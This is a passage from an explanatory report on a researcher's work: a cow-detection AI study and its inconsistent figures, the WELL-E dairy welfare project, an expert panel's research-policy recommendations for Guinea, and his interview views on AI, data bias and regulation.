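The program calculates $M_c$, a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel, and then $M_s$, a weight for each position in the image. Multiplying by these weights (the symbol $\otimes$) strengthens patterns and places that help to identify cows and weakens the background. The researchers compared the result with three standard detectors:

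| Detector | Precision | Recall | Average precision at 50% overlap | Average precision over 50–95% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 82.3% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 73.1% |
| YOLOv5 | 91.0% | 87.2% | 95.4% | 80.3% |
| YOLOv8 | 93.1% | 91.6% | 96.0% | 80.8% |
| YOLOv8 with CBAM | 95.2% | 92.7% | 96.8% | 82.6% |

Precision is the share of the program's boxes that contain a cow, and recall is the share of cows it finds. Average precision combines the two. Overlap is the area that the program's box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover, so boxes that fit tightly score higher in the last column.

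The program found most cows, but the benefit of CBAM is less certain. It improved precision by only 2.1 percentage points over plain YOLOv8 on 120 test images, and a different random split of the images might have changed that difference. Three of the cameras contributed three, five and six test images. The ceiling camera, which contributed three, had the lowest recall at 82.9%.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For five of the six cameras, the paper reports precision between 85.3% and 93.5% for the new program, all below the overall 95.2%. The sixth had only five test images, too few to raise the average that much. The overall and camera-by-camera scores may come from different images or different confidence thresholds. For the sixth camera, the paper gives a precision of 85.7%, a recall of 99.8% and an F1 score of 99.9%. The F1 score is a kind of average of precision and recall,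 so it can't be higher than both.

On the indoor wall camera, some of the program's supposed false alarms were real cows that the human labeller had missed, so its true precision there was higher than the figure in the paper.

The test's main weakness is that every camera used in it had also supplied training images. The paper describes the program as good at generalising, but it shows only that one program can handle six views of one farm. A project that plans to reach 100 farms also needs to test the program in barns with other layouts or breeds of cow, which would be harder.

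### Progress towards 100 farms

The 2023 plan was to start on two research farms, one in Québec and one in Ontario, and "quickly" expand to more than 100 across both provinces. McGill Reporter's *Artificial intelligence in the barn*, apparently from 2024, says that only the Macdonald farm had taken part. The Ontario farm was to join within months, followed in 2025 by about a hundred producers in Montérégie, a region near Montréal.

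McGill University's undated *Research spotlight* says the pilot is under way on both research farms and still describes the 100 farms as a plan. In October 2025 McGill mentioned cameras at one farm in Montréal, almost certainly Macdonald, since that is the last dairy farm on the island. There is no sign that the commercial farms have joined. Vasseur's earlier chair had collected records from 120 farms, but installing cameras in that many barns is a bigger job. Araújo and colleagues acknowledge that the initial cost could put off smaller farms.

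According to the same October 2025 update, the cameras track cows' movements, ear positions and walking patterns, which help to assess physical and mental health. The update gives no accuracy figures. The detection paper leaves emotions and behaviour for later work, and no WELL-E results from 2026 were found. So far, the chair has shown that software can find cows in images from its own farm. Its remaining aims are to predict the cows' welfare or lifespan and to give farmers advice that improves either.

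Work elsewhere suggests that predicting cows' lifespans is feasible. In *Prediction of Herd Life in Dairy Cows Using Multi-Head Attention Transformers*, Saki and Lipman (2025) used about 780,000 records from 19,000 cows on seven Australian farms, and their model accounted for 83% of the variation in how long cows stayed in the herd. But farmers decide when to cull a cow, so the model partly predicts their decisions, and a long stay does not prove that the cow was well.

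AI welfare monitoring is also entering commercial use without WELL-E. The British retailer Marks & Spencer is to use it on all 46 farms that supply its milk, according to DairyReporter's *M&S backs AI-powered herd monitoring as part of dairy welfare drive* (2026).

### Farmers' data and privacy

WELL-E's tools must comply with "the strictest privacy laws", according to Dairy Farmers of Canada. Barn cameras also film the people who work there, and a buyer or lender could learn a good deal about a farm's finances from its records of illness, milk and early deaths.

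Diallo said at the launch that the team would respect privacy and data security. He also committed the team to the FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. These goals can conflict, since more detailed records are more useful to other researchers but also reveal more about a farm. FAIR allows restricted access, so the team could publish a description of its data and let only approved researchers see the records.

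Under the funding terms, the researchers own their data and decide what to publish, whatever the results. This protects the research from interference by the dairy organisations that help pay for it, but it doesn't settle how much control farmers keep over footage from their barns. Federated learning, which Diallo also studies, would let the footage stay on the farm, but there is no sign yet that WELL-E uses it.

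## Research policy for Guinea and public advice on AI

### The fellowship and the African projects

The Next Einstein Forum chose Diallo as a fellow in 2018 and listed him for a session on AI and health at its gathering in Kigali on 27 March. According to the Forum's English profile, he applied for the fellowship to speed up a plan for genomic programmes across Africa that would suit the continent's diversity and needs.

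One scientific reason to want such programmes is that a test that predicts disease from DNA usually works less well in populations unlike the one that supplied its data. Most large genetic studies have recruited people of European descent, although people in Africa are genetically more diverse than people anywhere else. A hospital in Dakar therefore can't expect a test imported from Boston to be as accurate for its patients.

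The Forum names three African projects. Diallo co-led Acces Omic Senegal with IRESSEF, a Senegalese institute for health research, disease surveillance and training. The project was meant to lay the foundations in Senegal for precision health, which fits prevention and treatment to a patient's genes and other biological data. He was also leading work on a platform for monitoring pathogens in West Africa, and he founded wwwAfrica, a series of workshops on web technologies.

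What came of these projects is unclear. Neither of the Forum's biographies names a dataset, a publication or a group of patients from Acces Omic Senegal, or says whether the pathogen platform was ever used. They mention the wwwAfrica workshops without giving dates, places or attendance. Both seem to date from around the time of the fellowship, so they can't show what the projects achieved later.

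### The expert panel for Guinea

Diallo chaired the expert panel on Guinea's first national policy on research and innovation. The country's Ministry of Higher Education, Scientific Research and Innovation had asked for help from the Policy Support Facility, an EU-funded service of the OACPS that sends such panels to advise governments on research policy. The official dates were 16 December 2022 to 31 August 2023, according to OACPS's *Policy Support Facility (PSF) to support the Ministry of Higher Education*. The policy would have to coordinate nearly 400 public and private organisations, according to OACPS's *Policy Support Facility*, an account of the launch in Conakry.

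*Rapport de recommandations politiques pour le développement d'une stratégie de recherche* made 31 recommendations to the government in October 2023. Diallo shares credit for the report with the panel's three other members: Mafini Dosso (the rapporteur), Gabriel Lahlali and Gbago Laurent Onivogui. The section on using evidence in policy cites Dosso's earlier work, which suggests that she shaped that part. On the title page, the panel also thanks six people from the ministry for their support, including the minister, Diaka Sidibé, so it worked closely with the government it was advising.

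The panel first read existing documents and chose nine lines of enquiry. It then visited Conakry, where it interviewed officials, members of parliament, researchers, business people and civil society groups, some in focus groups. Afterwards it reviewed its draft recommendations with a national team and revised them.

Sources differ on how many people were consulted. The panel counted about 315 people from some 60 institutions, 232 men and 83 women. OACPS's *Développement d'une politique nationale de R&I en Guinée*, a results sheet, gives 200 representatives. At the closing event, described in OACPS's *Policy Support Facility in Guinea*, an OACPS official spoke of more than 500 people "throughout the country". The panel's figure is the most credible because it comes with a breakdown, though the highest figure may include people whom other experts met. The panel wanted to spread research resources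 more evenly across Guinea's regions, but its description of its methods mentions only one field visit, to Conakry.

Two other experts wrote a background report on the state of Guinean research. As OACPS's *Enhancing the R&I ecosystem in Guinee* summarises it, Guinea came last of the 27 sub-Saharan countries in the 2022 Global Innovation Index, private firms did little research, and there was no figure for the share of GDP spent on research. Yet Guinea ranked 54th in the world for collaboration between universities and businesses, which is odd given how little research its firms did. The index measures this collaboration by asking business executives for their opinion rather than counting joint projects.

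### The recommendations

The panel divided its recommendations very unevenly among eight areas:

| Area | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and governance | 9 | Create a national research and innovation agency |
| Innovation culture and evidence | 4 | Base research policy on regular surveys |
| Social and economic environment | 4 | Help firms to use research results |
| Funding | 2 | Set up a public fund for turning research into products |
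| People and skills | 6 | Train members of parliament in research policy |
| Infrastructure | 3 | Support centres of excellence in priority sectors |
| International cooperation | 2 | List the foreign and regional programmes open to Guinea |
| UN Sustainable Development Goals | 1 | Promote joint projects that serve the goals |

None of the 31 mentions AI by name, although several deal with digital skills and computing centres.

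The proposed agency would carry out policy for the ministry's two directorates, one for research and one for innovation. It would award grants to technology projects, study what particular industries need and help research institutes work with companies. It might later run a national research fund. A steering committee drawn from several ministries would oversee the policy, with a temporary team to support it.

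Such a committee makes sense because research on farming, health and mining concerns different ministries, and none can set priorities for the others. But a small research system could easily spend too much of its money and staff on coordination. The panel also recommended rationalising institutes that do similar work, which might free up some of both.

A new law would update the 2005 legal framework, give the agency its legal basis, and introduce grants, tax relief and loans for innovative firms. The timetable allowed one year of preparation, mainly to pass this law, and about four years to carry out the plan, followed by an evaluation.

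The national fund would draw on revenue from priority sectors, public and foreign grants, paid services and royalties from the sale of research results. The royalties would probably bring in little at first, because the panel found that Guinean research had few links with the economy. Most of the money would have to come from the state, the mining industry or donors.

Some of the funding advice needs checking. Diallo and colleagues recommend an African investment fund for innovation, IFIA, but their footnote links to the International Federation of Inventors' Associations, which has the same initials. Their example of an African Union grant programme for emerging diseases links to EDCTP, a partnership between European and African countries that funds clinical trials.

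The training proposals are not only for scientists. Members of parliament and finance officials would learn the purpose of research policy, because they decide the budget. University staff would learn to write and manage projects, which would help them compete for foreign grants. The panel also wanted better technical education and training for people who run business incubators.

Guinea has a severe shortage of researchers. According to the *Programme de recherche à impact pour la Guinée (PRIG)* (Ministère de l'Enseignement Supérieur et de la Recherche Scientifique, 2026), Guinean universities had 62,813 students in 2023–24, and only 3.5% were studying for a master's or a doctorate. Only 22% of the teaching staff had a doctorate.

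### The budget

The panel estimated that the policy needed $75 million to $125 million, or 0.3% to 0.5% of Guinea's expected 2024 GDP of $25 billion. The African Union's target of 1% of GDP would be $250 million.

According to the panel, research spending averaged 0.32% of GDP in sub-Saharan Africa, with 0.58% in Senegal and 0.07% in Côte d'Ivoire (both for 2015). The lower estimate would put Guinea close to the regional average. The comparison is rough, because national research spending includes what firms and donors pay, while the policy's budget would also cover training and administration.

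The panel compares the budget with one year's GDP, so it presumably means an annual sum. If it meant the whole five-year plan, Guinea would need only $15 million to $25 million a year, or 0.06% to 0.1% of GDP. Either way, Guinea was going to be short of money. At the closing event, Simona Mari, a European Commission official, told Guinea to rank the proposed activities and spread them over several years.

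### What Guinea has done since

According to the OACPS results sheet, the ministry was working towards a policy document with a five-year strategy, a research law, a national fund called FONARI and a reorganisation of the research institutes. No adopted policy or law could be found, although the panel had allowed only a year for the law.

In May 2026 the ministry was waiting for ANFIVRI, a national agency for funding research and innovation, to become operational. The agency's role resembles part of what the panel proposed. But Guinea's ten-year education plan for 2020–2029 already included a research fund, so the idea of national research funding did not come solely from the panel.

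Until ANFIVRI starts work, the ministry itself is running a competitive research programme. The Ministère de l'Enseignement Supérieur et de la Recherche Scientifique's *Appel à projets PRIG 2026* (2026) invites funding bids for four applied projects, one each in mining, agriculture, health and energy. Teams must combine several disciplines and include foreign partners, and 12 foreign scientists will judge the bids. Together the projects should train 12 doctoral and 20 master's students.

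This fits the panel's advice to fund multidisciplinary research in priority sectors, but on a far smaller scale. The four projects together will cost 16 to 20 billion Guinean francs, or about $2 million at 8,700 francs to the dollar. Spread over four years, that is around $500,000 a year, less than 1% of the panel's lower estimate if that estimate was annual. The programme is only part of Guinea's research spending, but the ministry says research as a whole accounts for just 3.5% of its budget.

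The government has also changed since the panel made its proposals. A list of ministries in the Journal officiel de la République de Guinée (2026) places innovation with communication and the digital economy, and leaves research with higher education. The panel had designed its agency to serve two directorates of the same ministry, so the agency would now have to work across two ministries. On 5 March 2026, Guinea's transitional legislature adopted new development laws to replace the 2022–2025 programme that had guided the panel. According to Programme Simandou 2040's *Programme de développement socio-économique durable et responsable Simandou 2040* (2026), the new laws keep and strengthen the old programme's ambitions, so most of the panel's advice could still apply.

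### The AI interview

Diallo gave his views on AI in an undated interview with the same OACPS research programme, probably in the middle or second half of 2023. He mentions having recently seen a fake picture of the Pope in a down jacket, which spread online in March 2023. According to the introduction, he had also recently chaired the Guinea panel, whose work ended in summer 2023.

He compares machine learning to school, where children work through exercises with known solutions until they can solve new ones. The comparison is fair for programs that learn from labelled examples, though children usually need far fewer examples.

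His main argument is that AI offers a large opportunity to African, Caribbean and Pacific countries because the skills are cheap to acquire. He says young people can build simple or average applications on a tablet or computer that costs less than $500. His most detailed example is a program that finds crop pests in photographs from phones or small drones.

This example is realistic because a student could download a small image-recognition model already trained on a huge collection of ordinary photographs, then adjust it with a few thousand labelled pictures of local insects. Such a model has about four million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, they take up about four megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photo, so the finished program can run on the farmer's phone without an internet connection.

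Large language models, by contrast, can be too big for a cheap laptop, which has about eight gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes just to load, and training it takes thousands of specialised chips. Diallo briefly acknowledges the need for "massive infrastructures for high-performance computing" but doesn't discuss who would pay for them or own them.

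The cheap tools also depend on expensive ones, since the student started with a model from someone with much bigger computers. Guinea can benefit from such models without training its own, as long as foreign companies and universities keep releasing them and they suit local needs. Using them is easier for insects than for Guinean languages such as Pular or Susu, which have little digital text for a model to learn from.

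The computer may not be the main cost either. Someone has to photograph the insects, and an expert has to identify them. Like the cow detector Diallo later worked on, the program also needs testing on farms that supplied none of the pictures. Even so, the computer's $500 price is more than a quarter of Guinea's annual GDP per person, which is roughly $1,800, based on a GDP of $25 billion and about 14 million people.

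Shared equipment and training could help. In *Over 50 Young Innovators Showcase Innovative Solutions at Regional Artificial Intelligence Bootcamp* (2025), UNDP, the UN's development agency, describes an AI course in Conakry that Japan paid for. UNDP also agreed in April 2026 to support technology hubs and AI training in Guinea, according to Njoya's *Guinea Signs UNDP Agreement to Advance AI and Digital Innovation* (2026). There is no sign that Diallo was involved in either.

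### Missing data and biased data

Diallo warns that AI systems trained on unrepresentative data may deny people a service. He gives his own application for life insurance as an example. He often travels in parts of Africa for which insurers have little data, and an insurer told him it couldn't cover him.

The story is about missing data, which is a different problem from biased data. Suppose that two in every 1,000 travellers to a region die each year, but the insurer has records of only 200 travellers, all of whom survived. By a common statistical rule, those records are consistent with a death rate as high as 3 in 200, or 1.5%. That is more than seven times the real rate, so a cautious insurer may charge for the worst case or refuse cover. With 20,000 representative records, it could be fairly confident that the rate was between about 0.14% and 0.26%.

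Now suppose the insurer has 20,000 records, all of contractors in war zones, of whom 1% die each year. Its estimate will be precise but five times too high for an ordinary traveller. More records of the same kind will only make the insurer more confident in the wrong number. It needs records of different people, or at least a way to correct for who is in the sample.

Refusals can also prolong the lack of data, because an insurer that turns travellers away never learns how many of them would have survived. Diallo is right that this could create new inequalities in regions with few records. But he doesn't claim that AI made the decision in his case, and an insurer could have refused him without AI, using the same 200 records. The insurer could also have offered a policy that excluded deaths in those regions, so the refusal was partly a business decision.

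### Regulation, training and access

Diallo wants governments to legislate quickly against the abuse of AI. In the English text he asks for rules to protect "companies" as well as people's identity, privacy and intellectual property. "Companies" may be a mistranslation, since the French word *sociétés* means both companies and societies, and his example is about harm to the public.

That example is the picture of the Pope. Diallo says informed people will see that such images are fake, but that people in villages and the poorest regions may not. He offers no evidence for this difference, and the picture fooled plenty of well-connected people in rich countries. National law would also have limited reach, because people can make a fake in one country and spread it in another. Regulating the platforms that distribute images and teaching people to check where a picture came from might do more.

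African institutions have since taken up the subject. The African Union's Executive Council approved the Union's *Stratégie continentale sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) in July of that year. Guinea held a four-day workshop on AI governance in 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *Guinea Advances Toward Ethical and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, has consulted 27 institutions about the country's data governance. These efforts cover much of what Diallo asked for, but the strategy and the workshop don't have the force of law.

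Diallo wants pupils to use computers from primary school and to get a solid grounding in mathematics and computer science. He had a computer himself at 11. The advice is sensible but will take years to show results, because a child who starts primary school now won't finish a degree for about 15 years. Schools also need electricity and trained teachers before computers are much use.

He is also concerned about people who will never learn to code. If a clinic or government office offers a service only through an app, it shuts out many elderly people and anyone without a device. The practical answer is to keep a counter or telephone line open, but this reduces the savings from automation, a cost Diallo doesn't discuss.

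Finally, he wants political leaders to understand AI well enough to decide on laws, training and infrastructure. The Guinea panel applied the same reasoning when it proposed courses for members of parliament and finance officials, though those courses are about research policy in general.

### Later statements

No later interview or article by Diallo on AI policy was found, including from 2025 and 2026. The closest source is a policy brief from the AITEK Innovation Summit (2024) on AI and business competitiveness in Côte d'Ivoire, in which he is thanked as one of three reviewers. Reviewers may disagree with a text, so the brief is not evidence of his own opinions.

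Diallo's known public views come almost entirely from one short interview, which he gave before AI systems became much more capable. Asked what it would take to use AI safely, he talked about misuse, unequal access and poor data. He did not mention job losses or the risk of people losing control of very advanced systems. The interview had only three questions and was for readers interested in development, so the omission doesn't show that he considers those risks unimportant.
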